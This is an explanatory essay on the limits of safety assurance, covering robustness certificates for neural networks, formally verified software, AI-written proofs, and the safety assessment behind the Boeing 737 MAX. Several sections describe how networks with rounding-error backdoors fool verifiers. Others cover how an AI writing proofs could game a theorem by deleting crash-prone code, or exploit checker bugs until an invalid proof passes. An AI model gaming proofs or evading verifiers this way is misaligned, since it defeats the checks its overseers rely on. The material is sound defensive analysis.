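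In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system as conforming to the relevant EU rules. Mobileye (2026) describes a year-long review of its processes, policies and the way it assigns responsibility for safety. The review is evidence about how the company manages safety, but not about whether a particular car can brake at 4 m/s² on the road it is driving on.

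## Robustness certificates for neural networks

Mobileye counts perception errors separately from its driving rules, and the software that identifies objects in camera images is usually a neural network. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make such a network mislabel an image. In the standard example, shown in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), a network labels a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Many proposed defences stopped the known attacks and then failed against better ones.

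A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer for a given input stays the same under any change smaller than a stated size, called the certificate's radius, whatever method an attacker uses. Some certificates limit the change to each pixel value separately, while others limit the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Certified robustness is an open-loop property, like those proved of the ACAS Xu networks, and it concerns only the stability of the network's output. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if the network is wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's label is both correct and certified at a given radius.

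### Computing a certificate

Consider a network with two neurons that looks at two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

A positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative score means "empty road". For a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the neurons output 1.1 and 0.3, so the score is 0.3 and the answer is "pedestrian".

Interval bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. If each pixel may change by 0.05, h₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The score is then at least 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, which certifies the answer. If each pixel may change by 0.1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the answer.

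But the answer is still safe at 0.1. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires a = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 0.8, and a cannot be both. An exact method works out which neurons can switch off. Here neither can, so the score simplifies to 2b − 0.5 and never drops below 0.1. The true limit is 0.15, twice what the intervals can certify. Exact methods scale badly, however. Mangal and colleagues cite tools that settled at most 80% of cases on a small network and needed up to five minutes per image.

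Another method needs less computation. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. In the example, each of the two layers stretches distances by at most √2, and replacing negative values with zero never stretches them. The score therefore changes by at most twice the Euclidean size of the input change, so a score of 0.3 cannot reach zero if the input moves less than 0.3/2 = 0.15. This bound is exact here, because lowering b by 0.15 brings the score to zero.

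In an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' factors usually gives a huge constant, and so a radius too small to be useful. The example avoids this because its first layer is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves distances) times a scale factor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds large networks from orthogonal matrices for the same reason.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and answers with the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the answer stays the same for any change with a Euclidean size below

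R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula works because changing the image by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches 50%, a tie, at r = 0.64. The two probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

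Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certificate holds only with some confidence, usually at least 99.9%. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 at that confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. The certificate covers only the vote, so an operator who runs the underlying network without it to save time loses the guarantee.

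### Current certified accuracy

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for changes measured by Euclidean distance. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported record results for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

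| Benchmark | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, another network | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Progress has been fast, partly because of extra training data. A design from 2021 certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the smallest radius, and a larger version trained with additional computer-generated images reached 77.7%. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are far behind. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

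### Which changes the radius covers

The most important assumption is that real changes are smaller than the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with 255 steps of brightness. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Euclidean size | Multiple of the 36/255 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every value one step brighter | 55/255 | 1.5 |
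| Thin fog that lightens every value by 10 steps | 554/255 | 15 |
| White sticker of 3 × 3 pixels on a black surface | 1,325/255 | 37 |

Even ordinary camera noise with a standard deviation of one step would usually fall outside the radius, so the certificate wouldn't apply. The network wouldn't necessarily fail, because random noise rarely changes a network's answer unless the noise is large.

Rotation has the same problem, since turning an image slightly moves every edge onto different pixels. Mangal and colleagues cite an attack in which stickers on stop signs made a network read the signs as speed limit signs.

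A larger radius would not solve this, because one that covered the white sticker would also cover painting over a small pedestrian, which should change the network's answer. For rotation, a better approach is to treat the angle as the input and certify a range of angles, as several teams have done. This works when a few numbers describe the change, but nobody has such a description for "a new object in the road", and Mangal and colleagues argue that no formal definition can capture when two images mean the same thing.

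### Rounding errors

The proofs above use real numbers, but computers round. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 significant binary digits, so the order of operations can change the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ but 2020 for 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020.

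Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors against honestly trained networks. They chose images that an exact verifier, MIPVerify, had certified, and dimmed each one until the verifier would only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer, and added random changes of less than a millionth until rounding errors altered it.

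The attack was tried on 32 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 32 images from CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the same network for each image. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate was 10% for MNIST and 41% for CIFAR-10. It was highest for CIFAR-10 on a fast graphics-card algorithm that rounds more coarsely, where the attack succeeded on 25 of the 32 images.

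These dimmed images are almost at the limit of what the verifier accepts. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. An honest developer could get most of the protection that looser bounds give by certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing if the attacker also designs the network, and they built a network that fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

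Zombori and colleagues added to a digit classifier a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the verifier MIPVerify in effect added it earlier, lost it to rounding, and got 0. The neuron works as a switch that is always off in MIPVerify's calculation. In the actual network, if the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, every label changes to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that attacks within a radius of 0.1 could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%.

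A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so they also built a version of the switch that spreads it over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. This version fooled the verifier in 92% to 99% of cases at the smallest ω they tried, and in every case at larger values.

The proposed defence is to alter every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and permanently disabled the switch about half the time. In a network where the switch still worked, the verifier found the problem for 98.3% of test images. A certifier could therefore approve only the altered network.

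More careful verifiers keep track of their own rounding, but this may not be enough. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1. Adding from left to right loses each 1 to rounding and gives 2⁵³, while adding the two 1s first gives 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds the 1s first and bounds its rounding error gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the result on a machine that adds from left to right.

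At a 2025 conference, the researchers behind the slides presented networks that exploit this gap. The hidden behaviour appears only on machines that use a certain precision or order of addition, and it provably misleads every rounding-aware verifier the team knew of. They have since built a verifier that allows for every order and can bound these backdoors, but they had not published it as of February 2026. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can vary between runs of the same software, so the problem is hard to avoid by testing on the intended machine.

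The program that issues certificates can also be wrong. Lipschitz certifiers often estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stopped at 1.6 in the two-pixel example, where the true constant is 2, the certifier would report a radius of 0.19, even though lowering b by 0.16 changes the answer. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found such flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, its code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Brau and colleagues also caution that Hu and colleagues train at reduced precision, so the record figures depend on the arithmetic of the whole process.

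For a company that certifies its own network, rounding error is probably a minor risk compared with fog or stickers, but it matters much more to a regulator who receives a network from a supplier with something to hide. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough for the computer to remove any rounding error, so that the verifier's calculations would match the network's exactly.

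### Inputs unlike the test images

Certified accuracy is an average over test images. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker who stays within the radius cannot push accuracy below this figure, provided that images of different classes are far enough apart and new images come from the same source as the test images. Under these conditions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at or above about 81.7% for a radius of 36/255. This bound does not cover night-time photographs from a car, which come from a different source. A system can compute a new certificate for each of those photographs, but the certificate will not show whether the label is right.

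Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee about correctness. It outputs a set of labels rather than just one, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

1. Take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each a score that is high when the network finds the true label implausible.
3. Use the 90th smallest score as a threshold.
4. For a new image, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

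The guarantee assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the other 99. With all orderings equally probable, the true label's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with n images and an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

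The 90% coverage holds however inaccurate the network is, because inaccuracy only makes the sets larger. But the 90% is an average, and coverage may be much lower for difficult images.

Coverage can also fall sharply when conditions change. The taxiing network that Watson and colleagues studied was much less accurate in the dark. If an engineer calibrates on bright images and scores the network's own answer 0 and every other answer 1, a 90% target produces sets that contain only the network's answer. Coverage then equals the network's accuracy, so it would fall from 91% in bright images to 54% in dark ones. The operator could not detect this drop from the size of the sets, which would stay the same.

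An attacker breaks exchangeability too, by choosing inputs on purpose. A conformal set is therefore no substitute for a certificate, even on familiar images.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because attacked images can have certificates too. If an attacker changes an image by more than its certified radius and moves it well inside the wrong class, the network certifies the wrong answer. Their example is a smoothed classifier that ignores its input and always gives one label 75% of the votes. With σ = 0.5, every image gets a certificate with a radius of at least 0.34.

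They also worry that certificates help attackers by revealing where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. More broadly, they fear "security theater", in which a company hears the word "guaranteed" and drops its other protections.

Mangal and colleagues had already made the case for certificates in 2023. If an attacker can change an image by at most r, and the image received has a certificate of radius r, the original lies within that radius and must have the same label. The attack therefore fails even if nobody notices it. A system can refuse to answer when it has no such certificate. Testing against known attacks cannot rule out future ones in this way.

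Both arguments are correct, and the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within the radius. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign can make larger changes. Mangal and colleagues accept that the limit is artificial and that few companies use certified defences, but they regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for critical uses. That seems right, because a network that changes its answer when every pixel shifts by less than one step of brightness is hard to trust around pedestrians, and a certificate can rule out that failure.

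## Verified software and AI-written proofs

A verifier can approve a bad neural network if the verifier's arithmetic differs from that of the machine running the network. Proofs about ordinary software also rely on unproved parts, which engineers call the trusted computing base. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, divide it into the specification, the tools that check and compile the program, and the libraries, operating system and hardware the program runs on.

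A sorting program can fail even if there is a valid proof that it always outputs numbers in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list has this property too, so the specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A faulty compiler could turn a correct program into incorrect machine code. Even with a good compiler, the program could run out of memory on a very long list and crash.

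Software has an advantage over drones and cars because a proof can be about the program itself, whose text determines what the computer should do. A proof about a drone relies on equations of motion that only approximate the drone.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

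The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The developers have since removed the assumption about the compiler. According to the seL4 FAQ, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, as long as the compiler uses only moderate optimisation. The current list of assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the hardware and some low-level code. The entry on boot code below follows an older version of the list from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

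| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | A programmer made a mistake in it |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | The chip overheats, or somebody tampers with it |
| The kernel manages the caches and the TLB correctly | The TLB keeps an out-of-date entry |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a consistent initial state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |

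The TLB (translation lookaside buffer) is a small store in the processor that records where a program's data sits in physical memory. If the kernel moves a page of memory from one program to another but the old entry stays in the TLB, the first program can still read the page. The proof's model does not include the TLB, so the proof cannot rule this out, and the developers review the relevant kernel code by hand.

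The list of assumptions is unusually dependable for the C code. According to the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, the prover needs either a proof or an explicit assumption for every function that the kernel can call, and it fails if one is missing. Papers on robots can omit a sensor assumption without any such warning. The hardware has no equivalent check, so the proof still succeeds if a chip has an effect that the formal model leaves out.

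### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for false assumptions in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. All three are distributed systems, which run on several servers and must keep the copies of their data consistent even if a server crashes or a message gets lost. The team read the code and specifications, and ran servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating system errors.

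"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi's server expected each network read to return a whole request, and a partial one crashed it |
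| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's client programs was true whatever the program did |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang. Others corrupted data without a crash. Chapar is supposed to ensure that no client sees an effect without its cause. In one test, a client stored a request, and a second client read it and stored a reply. The network then delivered a copy of an older update, which overwrote the request, so a third client saw the reply without the request.

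Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. The developers answered that consistency is guaranteed if the network has the properties their model assumes. They are right about the theorem, but anyone who ran Chapar on an ordinary network did not have that guarantee.

One crash happened in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a server has been offline and is more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server runs out of stack memory while using a recursive function to list the missed requests. The proof covers what the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

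IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. If a client resends "add one" because it got no answer, a server without this protection may add two. IronFleet's server did have the protection, but researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the omission from the specification and didn't consider it a bug, but the experiment shows that verification would not have caught the mistake if a programmer had broken this feature by accident.

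The worst tool failure came from two bugs together. IronFleet shipped with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build tool read a first line reporting no errors and stopped before the line reporting that the prover had failed. As a result, the build tool would pass any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

The same study also provides good evidence in favour of proof. The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement. They found none, although these rules are notoriously hard to get right. They then sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found protocol bugs in all four, 12 in total.

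Their explanation is that a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, while a mistake in the unverified shim layer can survive on its own. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between prototypes and products with many users, and 16 bugs in three systems are too few to estimate a failure rate. The 12 protocol bugs were only 2% of the 555 reports they sampled, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Verifying a protocol therefore seems to work very well against protocol bugs, but these are a small part of what goes wrong in a large product. They are perhaps an important part, since a protocol bug can affect every copy of the data at once.

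The team did not examine the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so the locations of the bugs they found don't show that those parts are free of bugs. The interface code they did examine is usually only a few hundred lines long, so it takes little work to test. Their toolkit, which tests the assumptions but not the verified code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Keel* (2026) used the same approach for a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel. The team fed the checker about 64 million deliberately damaged certificates to test whether the compiled C code behaves as assumed in the proof, though this cannot strengthen the proof itself. Keel never crashed or leaked memory, while the same inputs exposed five listed bugs in another checker.

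### Verified software in everyday use

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023, last revised January 2026) is the broadest source on verified software outside the laboratory. It describes more than 30 systems that are publicly available or that several users run in production. These include compilers, cryptographic libraries, aircraft software, an airport shuttle and software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

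Developers have proved very different properties of their software. CompCert's developers proved that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the source code. seL4's developers proved that the kernel meets its specification and has certain security properties, while the developers of another kernel, ProvenCore, proved only security. The effort ranged from less than one person-year to 250 person-years for Sizewell B. Huang and colleagues write that any verification success is relative to a specification and a set of hypotheses, so they avoid the term "bug-free".

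The survey shows that verified software can reach ordinary users. It is weaker evidence about how reliable that software is, because it covers systems that had already reached users and often had to rely on documents written by the developers. It also cannot show how many verification projects ran out of time or money before deployment.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

AI has sharply reduced the labour of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

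Writing a specification for each library would have been slow, so the team used tests that already existed. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, so that a testing tool can try millions of random inputs and look for crashes. Lim and colleagues describe how the team turned 239 of these into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
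2. Software joins the machine code to formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, which the core of the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched version.

Each theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The program has a single thread, has a fixed memory budget, and cannot load other libraries while it runs. Linux may respond in any way that the model of a Linux process allows.

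A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but Rocq checks every step, so people don't need to read them. They still have to trust the theorem statement, the models of the processor and Linux, Rocq, and the computer it runs on. Because the proof is about the compiler's output, they don't have to trust the compiler to translate the code correctly, though the team still relies on it to insert the memory checks.

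Claude found hundreds of bugs while formally verifying existing software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing rarely uses.

An AI that can edit the program could make the theorem easier to prove by deleting whatever might crash. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. They are publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not yet public. They have invited others to check all of this material.

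### Which program the proof is about

According to EconoTimes, the guarantee covers only the listed entry points and conditions and does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. OpenNET adds that problems could still arise from multiple threads, dynamic linking or malfunctioning hardware.

These limits affect most users, who run the libraries on Intel or ARM processors, usually without the added memory checks and often with several threads. The machine code they run differs from the machine code in the theorem. Both come from the same source code, so the proofs are good evidence about the code users run, but extending the theorem to that code is an engineering judgement. Where Claude had to patch a library, the theorem applies only to the patched version, and users who haven't installed the patch still have the bug.

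Part of this gap may close soon. The security company Zellic has published a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, the kind found in most desktop computers. Leip (2026) believes it is the first proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

Models of processors can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents' work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in Sail's formal model of RISC-V, which the proof had to assume was correct. The theorem also assumes that memory operations take effect in a fairly strict order, but the RISC-V standard lets chips reorder them more freely.

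Lim and colleagues make the more basic objection that a fuzz harness is a poor specification. They construct a small library that lets a program read a stream of data in pieces. The read function is supposed to stop at the end of the stream, but it compares the requested length with the length of the whole stream instead of what is left. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end.

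The harness for this library opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A single read never goes past the end, so the theorem is true for every input even though the library still has the bug. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks had a similar problem, since they covered single outputs and the near collisions developed over a series of turns.

The library is invented, so the example shows that the gap exists but not how often real libraries have bugs in that gap. Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with programs that can make any legal sequence of calls, and have released such programs for 29 libraries. Proving them will be harder, because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and each call can depend on all the earlier ones.

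### A false proof that passed two checkers

Nobody reads 600,000 lines of proof, so confidence in the proof depends heavily on the checker. In July 2026 somebody got an invalid proof past Lean, another widely used proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that getting an invalid proof past a checker is "virtually impossible", and that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

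On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no missing steps, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what had gone wrong.

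Lean's kernel makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. It treats statements as types and proofs as expressions, so it checks a proof by checking that its expressions have the right types. The bug affected certain definitions in which one data type contains another. When a parameter of the outer type did not appear in any of that type's fields, the kernel dropped the parameter while processing the definition and never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

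Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks these parameters before it passes a definition to the kernel. The disproof sent its definition directly to the kernel.

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameter, but a separate bug made it skip a check on a type name in one kind of expression. The disproof put an expression of that kind in the place that Lean's kernel ignored. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had carried over Lean's handling of such definitions.

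On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. A researcher at OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more mistakes. The developers have fixed these too, and nanoda had caught all of them.

De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that a second checker still works, since it took two different bugs to defeat both, but that users need current versions. That is right for proofs written in good faith, which would rarely trigger a bug in each checker by chance. It is less reassuring when an AI keeps trying until both checkers accept its proof, because repeated attempts can find a proof that exploits both bugs. Multiplying the two failure probabilities, as Mobileye does for its sensors, would then greatly underestimate the chance that both checkers fail.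 Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

A false proof that some library never crashes would probably get much less scrutiny than a disproof of a famous conjecture, because it would only confirm what the library's users already hoped. The proofs from Anthropic and Theorem use Rocq, so the Lean bug does not affect them, but they depend on Rocq's kernel just as Lean proofs depend on Lean's.

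### Verified properties, not verified software

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been verified. They should also list what the proof relies on and what it leaves out.

Keles argues that the old phrase was acceptable while proofs took years of expert work. Readers could assume that the researchers behind seL4 or CompCert had not proved something trivial, because they had reputations to lose and peer reviewers had examined their work. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than anyone can review that way. A proof is also harder to judge than a bug report, because a person has to study the definitions and the model behind it instead of running the program and watching it fail.

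seL4's own developers have given a similar warning. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, points out that people use "verified" for anything from the absence of division by zero to a proof that all behaviour matches a specification, and that even a strong proof doesn't mean zero bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI translate a software package into Lean and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but a proof about the translation applies to the package only if the translation is faithful. A customer told only that the software was "verified" would not know whether the proof was about the package or the translation.

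To follow Keles's rule, an honest developer only has to write one longer sentence. Anthropic and Theorem could say that 239 single-threaded RISC-V test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, given their models of the processor and Linux. An engineer planning to call one of the libraries from several threads on an Intel server could then see that she still needs to test that use.

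## Certified airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72

Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A330 based on safety assessments, not formal proofs. In a safety assessment, engineers list the ways a system can fail, judge how bad each effect would be and estimate how often it will happen. They then conclude that failures will be rare enough, given the harm they would do. This conclusion depends on assumptions, as a proof's does, and people on both aircraft were hurt or killed in circumstances the assumptions left out.

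Engineers rate the effect of a failure, and that rating sets the limit on how often the failure may happen. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) sets out the European scale used for the A330. The limits are much the same in the United States.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |
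| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few of those on board, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |

A rating that is one step too low therefore permits a failure 100 times as often.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack is high. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if the angle becomes too large. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushes the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

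MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

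Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that 0.6° was too little at low speeds. The stabiliser can move only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations would move it as far as it can go.

### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which lists four of the assumptions behind it:

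- Pilots easily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act at once to relieve the force on the control column, for instance with the trim switches.
- Pilots carry out the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, states in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing followed guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, in assuming that pilots would respond within 3 seconds.

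Boeing tested the assumptions in a flight simulator in 2012. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have, and pilots had to recover. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it, so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor or the other warnings one sets off.

The evidence for the higher limit was weaker still. KNKT contradicts itself on whether Boeing ever tried the full 2.5° in the simulator. It reports in one passage that pilots did so and that Boeing rated the effect as minor, but states in its analysis and findings that no simulator test went that far. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement before the next.

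The "major" rating also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. Two standard methods for tracing the causes and effects of failures are required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Boeing did not perform one of them, a fault tree analysis, for unintended activation. The rating didn't require a second sensor either. The assumptions about pilots therefore removed some of the checks that might have shown how much depended on them.

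### What the crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 21° too high. Engineers had fitted it the day before, and KNKT concludes that a repair company had most likely miscalibrated the sensor.

From take-off, the captain's control column shook, the usual warning of a stall, and his instruments showed different speeds and altitudes from the first officer's. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds.

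The captain pulled back on the column in less than 2 seconds. On a 737, this normally interrupts an electric nose-down command, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was active. The captain used the trim switches only after the 10 seconds had passed, and at the second activation he took 8 seconds to use them. The 3-second assumption therefore held for the column but not for the trim switches, which could interrupt MCAS. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.81° in 3 seconds and could reach its 2.5° limit in a little over 9 seconds.

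MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming each time, then handed over to the first officer without telling him to do the same. The first officer's trim inputs were too short to cancel MCAS's movements, which added up. The flight recorder recorded a force of 103 pounds on the column, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for a short effort, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

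A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to understand the problem, although Boeing had expected crews to do so in seconds. They then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely. Their defect report left out the shaking column and their use of the cutout switches, so neither the maintenance engineers nor the next crew learned of them.

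Boeing had also left MCAS out of the flight manual, with the FAA's agreement. Boeing reasoned that the function ran in the background and that an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser would handle any fault. But a runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started.

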